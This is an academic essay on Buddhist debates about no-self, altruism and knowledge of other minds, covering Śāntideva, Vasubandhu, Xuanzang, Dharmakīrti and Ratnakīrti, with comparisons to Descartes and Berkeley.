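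Harris poses a dilemma for Śāntideva. If Śāntideva stresses that persons are fictions, it is unclear why Anna should care about anyone's future, including her own, and the result is apathy. If he replies that she should care about her future self because causes and memories connect her closely with it, she has a reason to put that self ahead of Ben's, which leads to egoism.

Common sense supports two principles. One is that we ought to relieve suffering, whoever has it, provided this does not demand too much of us. The other is that we may give some priority to ourselves. Śāntideva uses no-self to discredit the second principle and then appeals to common agreement for the first. Harris thinks Śāntideva cannot reject one and keep the other, since both may depend on the same belief in lasting persons. He asks readers to imagine a world in which suffering occurs only in isolated, momentary mental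 events, and says he has no idea whether he would be obliged to do anything about it.

The example is so strange that it is hard to know what to conclude from it. A more familiar one suggests the opposite. A newborn baby with colic has no idea of a lasting self, and the adults who hurry to comfort it do not seem to rely on any belief about whether it will be the same person in twenty years. Siderits notes that a creature in pain will try to get rid of the pain even if it has no belief in persons, and that such a belief matters only for anticipating future pains. So people who stop believing in a self may well still judge a present pain to be bad, even if they lose ordinary prudence. Harris could answer that the adults still take the baby to be an enduring being, although it is not obvious that this is why they pick it up.

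If this is right, the argument doesn't lead to complete indifference, but it also doesn't establish the equal concern Śāntideva wanted. Anna has a reason to relieve Ben's toothache, but equal concern also requires that her relation to her own stream give her no additional reason to relieve her own. No-self removes one possible source of such a reason, a lasting self whose interests she has to protect. It leaves other possible sources, including the causal connections Siderits describes.

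### An argument or a meditation

Harris concludes that realising there is no self may *help* someone become a bodhisattva without giving her a reason she must accept. He also wonders whether Śāntideva meant his verses as an argument at all. In *Altruism in the Charnel Ground*, Harris notes that the verses occur in a chapter that otherwise consists of meditations. Several of these concern the repulsiveness of the body, and nobody reads them as proofs.

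Priest and colleagues consider this reading along with two others. In its favour, the passage begins and ends with instructions to meditate, and Buddhist teachers often used imagination to change how people feel. Against it, some of the verses first stood in the chapter on effort, so their author did not write them for meditation. Prajñākaramati also examines the passage with the technical vocabulary of Indian logic, checking whether each reason is established and conclusive. The passage could be both an argument and a meditation, since Buddhists regarded going over an argument as a form of meditation. But a meditation can succeed without its claims being true. Buddhaghosa's monk may lose his anger by asking whether he is angry with his enemy's urine, whether or not the question holds up as philosophy.

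On what Priest and colleagues call the abhidharma reading, the argument in the passage relies on sufferings being real and persons being unreal. Williams attacked this version of the argument. Priest and colleagues find it hard to attribute to a Mādhyamika, although Siderits, who contributed to the same volume, disagrees. The rationality reading, which they find in rGyal tshab, depends little on persons being unreal. On this reading, suffering is bad in itself, so it is a reason to act wherever it occurs. Anyone who thinks her own suffering is a special reason has to say what is special about her, and all beings are alike in wanting to avoid suffering. Favoring the relief of one's own pain is then as arbitrary as ignoring a pain because it will not come until tomorrow.

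Priest and colleagues reject this too. For a Mādhyamika, suffering is always somebody's, so "suffering is bad in itself" has to mean that anyone's suffering is bad, no matter whose it is. An opponent who grants this has already granted the conclusion. Their criticism is a little too strong, since an egoist may agree that Ben's toothache is bad and still deny that it gives *her* as much reason to act as her own would. The rationality reading neither begs the question against her nor refutes her, though it leaves her with something to explain.

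The most recent work has not shown that the ownerless argument works. The nineteenth-century Tibetan scholar Minyak Kunzang Sönam wrote a commentary that Douglas Duckworth translated into English in 2025. In the part available on Tsadra, he sets out an earlier verse as a formal proof: I should remove the suffering of others because it is suffering, like my own. The proof does not mention owners, so a Cartesian could accept it, just as a Cartesian could practise Buddhaghosa's meditation.

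Maroufkhani (2017), in *Selfhood and the Metaphysics of Altruism*, also finds Śāntideva's argument from no-self unconvincing, and bases altruism on a shared self instead. He draws on Abhinavagupta, a Hindu philosopher of the tenth and eleventh centuries who worshipped Śiva, to argue that a person can identify with subjectivity as such, and so act for a "we-self" more basic than the individual ego. This gives Anna a reason to help Ben that does not depend on denying either of them a self, but it requires a much larger self than Descartes believed in, and many people will doubt that such a self exists.

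*Two concepts of altruism* (Love of All Wisdom, 2010) describes an objection that Catholic critics of Buddhism have made to both approaches. They say that real altruism requires real others and grows out of meeting them. On this view, someone who helps Ben because there are no persons, or because there is really only one, has not yet taken any notice of him. Williams similarly worried that people would find such help cold and so benefit less from it.

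Siderits answers by appealing to emptiness. As long as a bodhisattva thinks that pains are real and persons are not, she may attend to the pain and overlook the person. Once she sees that pains are no more ultimately real than persons, she has no reason to rank persons lower and can attend to each of them as an individual. Siderits offers this only as a suggestion and says it has difficulties. The main one is that it gives up the contrast between pains and persons on which steps 6 and 7 depend. Anna could then care about Ben in particular, and find out whether he would like an aspirin or some company, but she could no longer justify this by saying that his toothache belongs to nobody.

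## Other minds without an external world: the Twenty Verses and Chinese Yogācāra

In the *Treasury of Abhidharma*, Vasubandhu could tell Ben's stream from Anna's by their bodies. He gives up this option in the *Twenty Verses* (*Viṃśikā*), a short poem with his own prose commentary, where he argues that people could have all their experiences without any objects, such as teeth, ears or dinner tables, existing outside experience. He still believes there are many minds, so he has to explain how they share a world, how they affect one another and what they can know of one another with nothing physical between them.

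### Appearances only

Vasubandhu defends a doctrine called *vijñaptimātra*, which Silk (2016), in *Materials Toward the Study of Vasubandhu’s Viṁśikā (I)*, translates as "Manifestation-Only" and others as "consciousness-only". Vasubandhu explains that "only" rules out external objects. What people take for a thing in the world is a cognition that looks like one, just as someone with an eye disease sees hairs or a second moon that aren't there.

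An opponent objects that ordinary things differ from such illusions in four ways:

1. A village appears in one place and not everywhere.
2. It appears there at certain times and not always.
3. Everyone present sees it, whereas only the patient sees the hairs.
4. Real food relieves hunger, and food in a dream does not.

Vasubandhu answers most of this by appealing to dreams. A dreamer also sees a garden or a woman at a particular place and moment, and an erotic dream can make a man ejaculate although nobody is with him. Later he argues that the idea of matter is incoherent. If an atom touches six neighbours, it has six sides, and so it has parts. If it has no sides, all seven atoms must occupy the same place, and a heap of atoms would be no bigger than one. The ground cannot be a single undivided thing either, because then one step would cross all of it. When the opponent says that people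 would notice if waking life were like a dream, Vasubandhu replies that dreamers don't notice they are dreaming until they wake up.

This threatens to leave Anna alone. If her coffee cup is only an appearance in her stream, then so are Ben's wince, his voice and the hand on his jaw, which are her only evidence of his mind. Descartes relied on God to resolve a similar doubt. Vasubandhu has no such guarantee and does not want to restore the external world.

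Scholars dispute whether this makes him an idealist, someone who holds that objects cannot exist unless a mind is aware of them. Kellner and Taber (2014), in *Studies in Yogācāra-Vijñānavāda idealism I*, discuss several who think it does not. Hayes and Hall read the poem as advice to stop at what appears, without positing anything behind it. Oetke points out that "no material bodies are objects of our experience" does not entail "there are no material bodies". Kellner and Taber think Vasubandhu does deny external objects, by the kind of argument he used against the self in the *Treasury*: there is no evidence for them, so they do not exist. They concede that he never states this conclusion, leaving readers to draw it.

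If they are right, Anna may dismiss tables for lack of evidence, but she will then want to know what evidence she has of Ben's mind. Vasubandhu gives her none in the *Twenty Verses*. He assumes that other streams exist and shows how they could exist without matter. Dharmakīrti later tried to prove that they do exist.

### A river of pus and the guards of hell

Dreams are private, so they do not explain why everyone present sees the same village. Vasubandhu therefore turns to hungry ghosts (*pretas*), whom Buddhists regard as beings reborn into constant hunger and thirst because of past deeds. A group of ghosts at a river all see it full of pus and guarded by armed men. They see the same thing because the results of similar deeds are ripening for all of them at once, so no such river need exist.

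Tzohar (2016), in *Imagine Being a Preta*, finds it ironic that Yogācāra authors use the ghosts to show that observers can agree without external objects, since realists cite such agreement as a reason to believe in those objects. The example is stronger because, in Buddhist lore, other beings see water where the ghosts see pus. If the river itself produced the agreement, it would be odd for only members of the same species to agree.

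Kassor (2022), in *Can We Know Others' Worlds?*, a review of Sonam Kachru's book *Other Lives*, suggests animals as an example for readers who don't believe in ghosts. Dogs see fewer colours than people do, and mantis shrimp respond to light in ways that people can hardly imagine. This shows that what a creature perceives depends partly on the creature, but not that there is no light, which is what Vasubandhu would need.

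Kachru draws a more modest lesson from the ghosts and dreams. In *Of Understanding Experience and the Experience of Understanding* (Columbia University Press), he writes that to have a world is to be "fitted to the environment one's actions have contributed to making". On this view, Anna and Ben are in the same world because their past actions have made them similar kinds of being. Kachru finds no kind of experience that could be the standard for all the others, so human waking life is one of many ways of having a world.

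Vasubandhu uses the example of hell to answer all four of the opponent's points. The beings there see guards, dogs, crows and moving mountains of iron at the same places and times, and the guards torture them, even though the guards do not exist. Vasubandhu argues that if the guards were real beings born in hell, they would suffer its torments too, and could not stand on the burning iron floor long enough to hurt anyone. He adds that if everyone there were torturing everyone else, nobody could tell who was a guard, and people of equal strength would not be so frightened of one another.

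The opponent suggests that the guards might be like the animals that Buddhists say live in heaven. Vasubandhu answers that those animals enjoy heaven, whereas the guards do not suffer in hell. The opponent then proposes that the prisoners' deeds produce guards made of matter. Vasubandhu asks why the result should appear outside each prisoner's own stream of cognition if the deeds leave their traces within it.

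That reply also implies that a shared world is a set of matching private ones, since each prisoner has his own hell and the hells match. In Silk's translation, they match through a common ripening of "individual karmic deeds". *Twenty Verses on Consciousness-Only*, an English version of the monk Xuanzang's 661 Chinese translation, has "identical acts" instead. That sounds more like something the prisoners hold jointly, but in the Chinese version too the traces lie in separate streams.

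The hell guards also raise the problem of other minds, although Vasubandhu does not remark on it. They walk, wave their arms and pursue their victims. Descartes only wondered whether hats and coats might conceal automata, whereas Vasubandhu accepts that this whole class of apparent people has no minds. His reasons concern what a being born in hell would have to undergo, so they would not help a prisoner tell whether the figure screaming beside him is a fellow sufferer or another appearance.

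### Influence without bodies

Similar karma can make people's experiences match, but contact also requires one mind to affect another. Audiences in two cinemas can watch the same film at the same time without affecting each other. When Ben tells Anna that his tooth hurts, she should hear it *because* he said it.

The opponent raises this point in verse 18 by asking about teachers. Buddhists think that good and bad company and true and false teaching affect people. If all of Anna's appearances come from changes in her own stream, it is hard to see how anyone could teach her anything. Vasubandhu replies that streams influence one another. A particular appearance in one stream gives rise to a particular appearance in another, without an external object to carry the effect.

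The opponent then asks how a butcher can kill a sheep if neither has a body, and how the butcher can be guilty. Vasubandhu appeals to cases of mental influence that his opponents already accept. Demons make people lose their memory, and the monk Mahākātyāyana used his powers to give a man called Sāraṇa a vision in a dream. In the same way, he argues, an event in the butcher's mental stream causes a change in the sheep's stream that obstructs its life force and ends its life.

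In verse 20 Vasubandhu cites a story in which the Buddha asks a householder named Upāli how three forests came to be empty of people. Upāli has heard that the anger of sages emptied them. The Buddha tells the story to show that violence of the mind is worse than violence of body or speech. Vasubandhu observes that the story would not show this if spirits friendly to the sages had done the killing for them. All this evidence comes from Buddhist scripture and lore, so it could persuade Buddhists but few other people.

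Without bodies, it is much less clear what separates two streams. Vasubandhu reinterprets the sense organs as *seeds*, so the "eye" in the Buddha's teaching is a disposition in a stream from which a visual appearance grows. Ben's eyes and teeth are therefore no longer physical things in a different place from Anna's. The remaining difference is that each appearance grows from a seed in its own stream, and each deed leaves its trace in the stream of the one who did it. Ben's speech can trigger Anna's hearing, but her hearing grows from a seed in her own stream.

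This resembles the later Buddhist comparison with the clay and the potter, and it has the same difficulty, which is more serious here. In the *Treasury*, a sound and an ear came between a teacher's mind and a pupil's. Here one mental event leads directly to another, both within a stream and between streams. To say that the seed is Anna's presupposes a boundary around her stream. Siderits's dense clusters of causes don't help much, since his example relied on a nose and an ear in different rooms, and here there are only appearances of rooms. The strength of an event's effects doesn't settle the boundary either, because the butcher's act affects the sheep more than any other event in its life and still belongs to the butcher.

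A realist may also object that if Anna's stream can receive effects from outside it, the outside cause might as well be matter. Vasubandhu's best answer is that the idea of atoms makes no sense, whereas everyone already accepts that there are minds. In his comments on verse 10, he adds that one cognition cannot have another as its external object, since that would contradict the doctrine that there are only appearances. Ben's ache may therefore cause something in Anna, but it is never what she is aware of.

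### Knowing one's own mind no better

That restriction creates a problem about people who are said to be able to know other minds, such as the trained monk whom the Buddha described to King Ajātasattu. In verse 21 the opponent asks whether they really do. If they do not, the description is false. If they do, then they know something outside their own minds, and the doctrine of appearances only is false.

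Vasubandhu replies that they do know other minds, but inaccurately. He says that "it is as with knowledge of one's own mind", which he also considers inaccurate. In his view, neither kind of knowledge reaches the mind as a buddha knows it, in a nature that words cannot express. Both present a false appearance because people still divide experience into a grasping subject and a grasped object.

When Ben attends to his toothache, there seems to him to be a Ben who notices and an ache that he notices. Vasubandhu regards this division as a construction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the *Treasury* contains a similar idea, that a moment of awareness appears to consist of a subject and an object although there is no separate subject in it. A monk who reads Ben's mind makes the same mistake by taking himself to be the knower and Ben's pain to be the thing known. Nasu (2019),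 in *The Knowledge of Others' Minds in the Viṃśatikāvṛtti*, describes the mind in both cases as "fractured" into a subjective mind taken as one's own and objective minds taken as other people's.

Nasu also thinks that, for Vasubandhu, people's failure to know other minds accurately proves that there are no external objects. That seems too strong. A person can know a real thing inaccurately, so inaccurate knowledge doesn't establish whether its object is external. Vasubandhu's reply shows only that mind-reading is compatible with his doctrine.

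Descartes claimed to be most certain that he was a thinker having thoughts. Vasubandhu thinks people are mistaken to divide the thinker from what it thinks about. Anna's self-knowledge therefore becomes more like her knowledge of Ben, but only because she has lost confidence in her self-knowledge, and she learns nothing new about his tooth.

Vasubandhu shows that knowledge of one's own mind and knowledge of other minds contain the same error, but one can still be better than the other in some respects. He never suggests that Ben could be wrong that something hurts. Anna, who cannot read minds, could easily be wrong about it.

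Vasubandhu does not say whether a buddha, who no longer divides experience into subject and object, would still find Ben's mind and Anna's separate. If the division between knower and known is an error, one might suspect that the division between minds is too. Vasubandhu does not draw that conclusion, and his account of teaching and killing requires many mental streams. He ends the poem by saying that the doctrine in all its aspects is beyond people like him and beyond reasoning.

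### Xuanzang's mirror

In China, Xuanzang (602–664) and his pupil Kuiji (632–682) took up the problem of verse 21. According to Li (2019), in *Through the Mirror*, they thought an answer had to show that other minds really exist, that people can perceive them, and that these minds depend on the perceiver's mind to appear to it.

Kuiji first reports an answer he attributes to Sthiramati, an Indian commentator of the sixth century. On this account, images resembling other minds arise within a person's own awareness, but the person never perceives another mind. Li objects that this leads back to solipsism. She imagines trying to put herself in the place of Cindy, who is looking at her cat, and finds that she pictures the cat but not Cindy's mind.

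Xuanzang and Kuiji preferred an answer that they credited to another Indian master, Dharmapāla. Xuanzang says that consciousness knows another mind in the way a mirror reflects, with an external thing seeming to appear in it. It does not seize the other mind as a hand seizes an object, or light it up as the sun does. The Buddha had used a mirror to convey how clearly a trained monk sees other minds, but Xuanzang uses it because a mirror shows a thing without touching it.

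The comparison rests on a distinction between two kinds of object. An *intimate* object is an image that a consciousness produces within itself and perceives. A *remote* object exists apart from that consciousness and serves as the model for such an image. When Anna knows of Ben's ache, his ache is the remote object and her image of it is the intimate one. Her image depends on his mind, so she can know about his mind, but everything she perceives directly is her own. Kuiji adds that even a buddha does not take another mind as an intimate object, so complete awakening would not merge Anna's mind with Ben's.

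Remote objects also occur inside a single person. These philosophers distinguish eight kinds of consciousness: the five senses, ordinary thought, a seventh kind that mistakes the store consciousness for a self, and the store consciousness itself. When Anna sees something blue, her visual consciousness forms its own image of blue, modeled on a picture of the world that her store consciousness has developed. Kuiji counts this picture as a remote object of her sight, alongside the minds of other people. Anna's sight therefore reaches another part of her own mind only through an image, just as she reaches Ben's mind only through an image. So perceiving through an image cannot be what divides one person from another. The bundling problem also arises within each person, since something has to make Anna's eight consciousnesses one mind.

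Interpreters disagree about what the mirror comparison means. Louis de La Vallée Poussin, who translated Xuanzang's work into French in 1928, understood it as *reproduction*, in which a person's mind generates an image of another mind just as it generates its image of the material world. Dan Lusthaus understands it as *projection* by a mind that is closed but can still be affected by outside stimuli, including other minds. Lambert Schmithausen objects that Lusthaus treats these philosophers as realists, although they rejected the view that people perceive things independent of the mind.

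Li thinks both readings are wrong to start from a solitary mind and what it can produce. If Anna reproduces Ben's ache by imagining it as hers, she turns his experience into her own and no longer encounters him as another person. Li proposes that the mirror *reveals* another mind in the second person, as a "you". On her reading, other minds are remote because they form the shared background of each person's experience, just as the store consciousness's picture of the world is the background of a glimpse of blue. In *What is shared by bodhisattvas and their target audience?*, Li (2025) illustrates the second person with Jay Garfield's example of infants, who respond to their parents without working out what the parents intend and without merging with them.

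La Vallée Poussin's reading fits Xuanzang's wording best, because Xuanzang speaks of a model and of an image that consciousness forms from it. Li's worry that Ben disappears has more force against Sthiramati, since in Xuanzang's account Ben's mind must exist as the model for Anna's image. Li also says that people experience other minds directly in the second person, but this is hard to reconcile with Xuanzang's denial that such knowledge is intimate. Her reading describes how people meet one another, but it goes beyond what the mirror was meant to explain. It also doesn't answer a sceptic, since the prisoners in hell could presumably address a guard as "you".

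Neither Xuanzang nor Kuiji shows how Anna could check that her image has a model. Xuanzang says that a consciousness can arise without a remote object. If Anna sometimes forms images that have no model, she needs a way to tell when Ben's mind is the model for one. The mirror analogy explains what it would be to know another mind, if there is one.

### A shared world and a reason to care

Li connects the mirror with compassion. According to Xuanzang and Kuiji, the seventh consciousness mistakes the activity of the store consciousness for an unchanging self and treats other minds as separate and unrelated to it. Someone who corrects this mistake sees that her mind and other minds depend on one another. Li presents this as a possibility, since the same person may also go on being selfish.

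In her 2025 paper she says her earlier account was incomplete, because people not only meet one another as individuals but also build and change a common world, which she calls a lifeworld. She draws on Kuiji's commentary on the *Vimalakīrti Sūtra*, a popular Indian scripture about a lay bodhisattva. Kuiji divides the ordinary world into the beings who live in it and the material setting that depends on them, as branches depend on a root. Bodhisattvas who want a pure world should therefore work on the people, and the setting will improve as the people do. Kachru avoids "lifeworld" when he writes about Vasubandhu, because in modern philosophy the word suggests a world that depends on people's attitudes and norms, which is more than he finds in Vasubandhu's idea of a form of life. The word suits Kuiji's commentary better, since the aim there is to change how people live together.

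The kind of influence by which a teacher helps a pupil can also do harm. In Vasubandhu's story, sages emptied three forests with their anger. If he is right, Anna's resentment could hurt Ben even if she never said or did anything unkind, so she has a reason to watch her thoughts if she already cares whether he gets hurt.

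## Dharmakīrti's proof of other minds and Ratnakīrti's refutation

Vasubandhu assumed that there are many mind-streams. Dharmakīrti, who worked in the same Yogācāra tradition in the sixth or seventh century, tried to prove it. His treatise, the *Santānāntarasiddhi* ("Proof of Other Streams"), survives only in a Tibetan translation. In *Dharmakīrti: "Proof of the Existence of Another Continuum"* (1983), Katsura Shōryū explains why the subject was awkward for Yogācāra philosophers. If they denied that anything exists outside the mind, they came close to solipsism. A bodhisattva would then have nobody to save, and the Buddha's knowledge of other minds would make no sense. But if they admitted minds other than their own, they moved back towards accepting an external world.

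Kachru, in *Ratnakīrti and the Extent of Inner Space* (2019), credits Dharmakīrti as the first philosopher in any tradition to recognise explicitly that solipsism threatens what we can know, though he calls this "perhaps a dubious honor". Such claims depend on which texts have survived, but this one is plausible. Vasubandhu had discussed how trained mind-readers know other minds, without asking what reason an ordinary person has to believe that other minds exist. Dharmakīrti asked this about a thousand years before Descartes's follower Cordemoy did.

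### Blue and the awareness of blue

Vasubandhu had attacked the idea of atoms, and Dharmakīrti added his own argument that there are only appearances. If two things are distinct, he reasoned, we should be able to find one without the other. But nobody ever finds blue without an awareness of blue, so blue and the awareness of it are not distinct. The same holds for a pot or heat, and Henkel concludes that the world consists only of states of awareness.

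Henkel compares this with a challenge from George Berkeley (1685–1753), the Irish philosopher who also denied the existence of matter. Berkeley asked his readers to conceive of an object existing outside any mind, and pointed out that anyone who tries is already thinking of it. Both arguments have the same weakness. We can't find something without being aware of it, so we would never find blue without an awareness of blue even if the sky stayed blue when nobody was looking. Dharmakīrti's argument still carried great authority among later Yogācāra philosophers, and Ratnakīrti eventually used it against other minds.

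### From an act to a mind

At the dinner table, Dharmakīrti's inference would go like this:

1. When Anna means to say something or reach for her cup, she is aware of meaning to, and the words or the movement follow. When she has no such intention, they do not occur. So purposeful acts come from a mind.
2. She also experiences purposeful acts that seem to come from outside her, such as Ben's telling her that his tooth hurts.
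3. If the intention behind these acts were in her own stream, she would be aware of it, and she isn't.
4. The acts must have some cause.
5. So the intention behind them is in another stream, and another stream exists.

Dharmakīrti says that because mind causes speech and movement, "on the basis of the effect, we shall cognize the cause".

No step of the inference refers to a self. Henkel notes that Dharmakīrti regards what Berkeley would call a mind, spirit or soul as only a stream, with no unchanging substance beneath it. "Anna's intention" therefore means an intention that occurs in a particular stream. The inference relies on a boundary between streams but does not explain what makes it. It requires only that some intentions are present to Anna and others are not.

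The third step depends on this tradition's doctrine of *reflexive awareness* (*svasaṃvedana*), according to which every mental event is aware of itself without a separate observer. If that is right, no intention in Anna's stream could escape her notice. Henkel mentions a worry, about a similar step in Berkeley, that people can deceive themselves about what they have chosen. An addict, for example, may insist that he did not choose his cravings. Dharmakīrti could reply that the addict still feels those cravings, whereas Anna does not feel Ben's toothache.

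### The wince in the kitchen

Most of Dharmakīrti's opponents were realists, who believed in an external world. A realist would say that Anna can infer Ben's pain because his wince is a movement of a real face, and that an idealist, who denies external objects, has no such evidence. Dharmakīrti replies that we learn about another mind by perceiving an act, not from its mere existence. If its existence were enough, everybody would know about every mind, since purposeful acts are going on everywhere. But Anna learns nothing when Ben winces alone in the kitchen. Realists must therefore also start from how an act appears to them and infer a mind from that appearance.

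This is a good answer to anyone who thinks idealists have a special difficulty here. It doesn't help against a sceptic, because it shows only that realists and idealists are in the same position. The realist can also say more about how the appearance is connected with Ben, since light travels from his face to Anna's eyes. Dharmakīrti has to suppose, as Vasubandhu did, that an event in one stream can produce an appearance in another with nothing physical in between.

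Realists also ask, as Vasubandhu's opponent did, why people agree. If Anna and Ben describe a tree in the same way and there is no tree, the simplest explanation may be that Ben and his description are further appearances in Anna's mind. Dharmakīrti responds with the example of two people with the same eye disease. Both see two moons and agree about it, although there is no second moon. They agree because similar causes are at work in each of them. Henkel adds that a person and a bat would probably describe a tree very differently if they could talk, since they perceive it so differently.

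The real moon helps to cause both patients' experiences, but it can't explain why both of them see an extra one. The example therefore shows that being alike can make people agree about something that is not there. But it doesn't show that they would agree if there were no external objects at all, and Dharmakīrti needs this stronger claim.

### People in dreams

Dharmakīrti devotes most of the treatise to dreams. Anna might dream that Ben complains about his tooth. She is not aware of intending the complaint, so by Dharmakīrti's reasoning she should infer that another mind caused it. But when she wakes up, she finds that only her own mind was involved. Since Yogācāra philosophers compare all of waking life to a dream, she may wonder why the inference should be any more reliable when she is awake.

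His first reply is again that the realist has the same problem. Indian logicians required that a sign never occur without the thing it is a sign of, a relation they called *pervasion* (*vyāpti*). Smoke is a sign of fire because there is never smoke without fire. If people talk in dreams when no other mind is present, talk is not a reliable sign of a mind, and the realist can't infer minds from waking talk either. The realist may object that dream talk isn't real talk, because nobody's lips are moving. But Dharmakīrti has already argued that realists, too, reason from appearances, and Ben talking can appear the same in a dream as at dinner.

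Dharmakīrti also claims that the dreamer's inference is valid within the dream, because he judges a cognition by whether people who act on it succeed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ratnakīrti*, philosophers in Dharmakīrti's tradition counted an awareness as true if a person who acts on it can be certain of attaining her aim. In the dream, Anna asks Ben how long his tooth has hurt, he tells her, and they carry on talking. She goes wrong only if she acts on the inference after waking, for example by phoning Ben's dentist.

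This reply concedes too much. If Anna can successfully treat the Ben in her dream as having a mind when he has none, she could do the same with the Ben across the table. A solipsist could agree that treating people as if they had minds always works, and still deny that they have them. Anna may learn from her success how to act toward Ben, but not whether he feels pain.

In a more obscure passage, Dharmakīrti says that another mind may cause an appearance after "an interruption in time". Henkel thinks a plausible reading is that people in dreams depend indirectly on people the dreamer has met. He cites studies in which people blind from birth reported dreams without visual images, which suggests that dreams are made from earlier experience. On this reading, pervasion still holds, because dream talk ultimately comes from other minds, though not from the one it seems to come from.

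But Anna can dream of a conversation that nobody ever had, so other people can have supplied only its ingredients. And if traces of earlier complaints can produce the complaint in her dream, such traces might also have produced the complaint she hears at dinner. Yogācāra philosophers already believed that appearances arise from traces within a person's own stream. Anna could conclude at most that some other mind once affected hers, not that Ben has a toothache tonight. Henkel thinks the last two replies together defeat the dream objection. They seem to show that dreams don't favour the realist, but a solipsist could accept nearly everything in them.

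### The parrot and the staircase

Henkel raises the further difficulty that, if "purposeful" means "coming from a mind", Dharmakīrti assumes what he needs to prove when he calls Ben's complaint purposeful. An idealist could answer that everything comes from some mind, so the only question is whose. Henkel considers this answer insufficient because it does not explain why we treat people's words, but not a parrot's, as expressing what the speaker means.

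He finds a better answer in Dharmakīrti's appeal to success. Someone who tries to have a conversation with a parrot soon gives up, whereas most conversations with people go well enough. Descartes expected his talking machine to fail in the same way. The parrot's words are still a sign of a mind, that of the person who first spoke them. Dharmakīrti accepts that an act can occur in one place and the intention behind it in another. If Anna throws a stone, its flight is purposeful, and the purpose is hers. If somebody pushes Ben down the stairs, Ben's fall is purposeful too, but the purpose belongs to the person who pushed him.

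The Indian philosopher R. K. Sharma argued in 1985 that the example of the stairs ruins the proof. To infer Ben's intentions from his movements, Anna must first know that her own movements always go with her own intentions. If somebody else's will can move her body, that rule is false, and she can't apply it to Ben.

Henkel replies that Sharma has mistaken an argument by remainder for an argument from analogy. An argument from analogy, such as Mill's, extends to Ben what Anna has found in her own case. On Henkel's reading, Dharmakīrti argues that purposeful acts come from some mind and that Ben's do not come from Anna's, so they must come from another mind. A fall down the stairs after a push does not contradict the first premise, since the push came from somebody's mind. Chakrabarti (2011), in *Troubles with a Second Self*, still treats the argument as a form of analogy, although he says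 that Dharmakīrti puts it more cautiously than Mill does.

Henkel is right about the form of the argument, but Sharma's worry returns when we ask how Anna knows that all purposeful acts come from a mind. She has observed the connection only in herself, so she is generalising from one case, as Mill's critics complained. Abhinavagupta, the Hindu philosopher whom Maroufkhani draws on, made a subtler objection about a thousand years ago. In Chakrabarti's account, Abhinavagupta says Anna has observed that "I am uttering words" goes with "I want to speak". At dinner she observes "that body is emitting words", which is a different sort of event, so her earlier observation doesn't support the inference. She could count the two as the same sort if she already regarded Ben as someone who can say "I", but then the proof would assume its conclusion.

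Dharmakīrti has a partial defence. He grants that Anna experiences her own acts and other people's acts differently, but thinks she can recognise both as purposeful. She also hears her own voice, which is the same kind of sound as Ben's. If the sign is audible speech, she doesn't need to credit Ben with an "I" before she notices it. But she does need to think of a wish to speak that she is not having, and Abhinavagupta's objection still applies to that.

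### Berkeley and God

Berkeley began from a similar observation. When he opened his eyes in daylight, he could not choose what he would see. He held that ideas can come only from a mind, so he inferred that some other will produced what he saw. These ideas were so steady and orderly that he took this will to be God's. In his view, people agree about what they see because God gives them matching ideas.

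But if, as Berkeley holds, God produces everything that Anna sees and hears, then God also produces the sight of Ben's wince, and she has no need to suppose that Ben exists. Henkel, following Jonathan Bennett and Avramides, thinks that Berkeley never satisfactorily answers this objection. Berkeley argues that the regularity of experience keeps us alive, so whoever produces it must be benevolent. Henkel points out that a torturer also has to keep his victim alive and alert, and might make the torture worse by giving her imaginary loved ones to worry about. Berkeley may therefore have avoided solipsism without showing that any mind exists besides Anna's and God's.

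Dharmakīrti avoids this by inferring separate finite minds from purposeful acts, and by explaining people's agreement through similar causes within each of them. But he can't do this if he also says, as in the quick answer about the parrot, that everything Anna experiences comes from either her mind or another's. Thunder would then be evidence of another mind too, which would soon lead him to Berkeley's position. He has to distinguish speech from thunder before making the inference. He also has no equivalent of Berkeley's God to keep everyone's ideas matched. Similar causal histories might explain why Anna and Ben see the same tree, but if no tree has shaped those histories, it is unclear why they should match in such detail.

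### Ratnakīrti on the inference

Ratnakīrti, a scholar at the Buddhist monastery of Vikramaśīla in India in the first half of the eleventh century, attacked the proof even though he belonged to the same philosophical tradition as Dharmakīrti and accepted the argument about blue. Most of his surviving philosophical works are clear, compact restatements of the rambling ones of his teacher, Jñānaśrīmitra. He argued against Dharmakīrti's conclusion in a short treatise, the *Santānāntaradūṣaṇa* ("Refutation of Other Streams").

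Chakrabarti, who simplifies a very intricate text, describes two arguments. One is about how we know that something is absent. To establish that there is no smoke without fire, people have to look at places without fire and find no smoke. Similarly, to establish that there is no speech without a mind, Anna has to find cases where there is no mind and observe that there is no speech either. But failing to perceive a thing shows that it is absent only if we would have perceived it had it been there. Anna can tell by looking that there is no elephant in the kitchen, but she can't rule out an odourless gas that way.

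Ratnakīrti asks whether the mind that Anna wants to prove is something she could perceive:

1. If she could perceive it, then her never having perceived it shows that it does not exist.
2. If she could not, then her failure to perceive it shows nothing, and she can never be sure that a mind is absent.
3. In that case, she cannot establish that speech is absent wherever a mind is.
4. She could establish this by perceiving other minds directly, but then she would not need the inference.

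Anna's silence when she has no wish to speak doesn't establish this connection, because it shows only what happens when her own wish is absent. The rule she needs is about minds in general, including those hidden from her.

Ratnakīrti's argument is strong against Dharmakīrti, because Dharmakīrti accepted that an inference needs a rule with no exceptions. It is much weaker against the modern philosophers who say that Ben's pain is the best explanation of his behaviour. Physicists can believe in electrons without first finding a region that has none and checking that their instruments detect nothing there. If Anna reasons in the same way about Ben's pain, she escapes Ratnakīrti's dilemma but gives up the certainty that Dharmakīrti wanted.

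### A boundary that never appears

Ratnakīrti's other argument is that the idea of another stream makes no sense. If there were one, Anna's own stream would have to appear to her as distinct from it, as not distinct from it, or as neither. The third option is a contradiction. The second is false, since she plainly doesn't experience herself as being the same as Ben. The first fails because a distinction between two things can appear only if both of them do. Someone who has seen only one of two shades of blue cannot see that they differ. Ben's stream never appears to Anna, so she cannot perceive that it is distinct from hers.

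Henkel connects this with the argument about blue. Anna never finds Ben's anger apart from her own awareness that he is angry. If blue is nothing more than the awareness of blue because the two always occur together, then by the same reasoning Ben's anger is nothing more than Anna's awareness of it. Saying that Ben is angry would only describe Anna's own mind.

A realist has no reason to accept this. Two people asleep in adjoining rooms are distinct even though the difference between them appears to neither. Ratnakīrti can move from "no difference appears" to "there is no difference" only because he thinks nothing exists without appearing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares awareness to a light that makes up the substance of what it shows, so anything it does not light up does not exist. Dharmakīrti can't easily object, since his argument about blue relies on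 a very similar idea.

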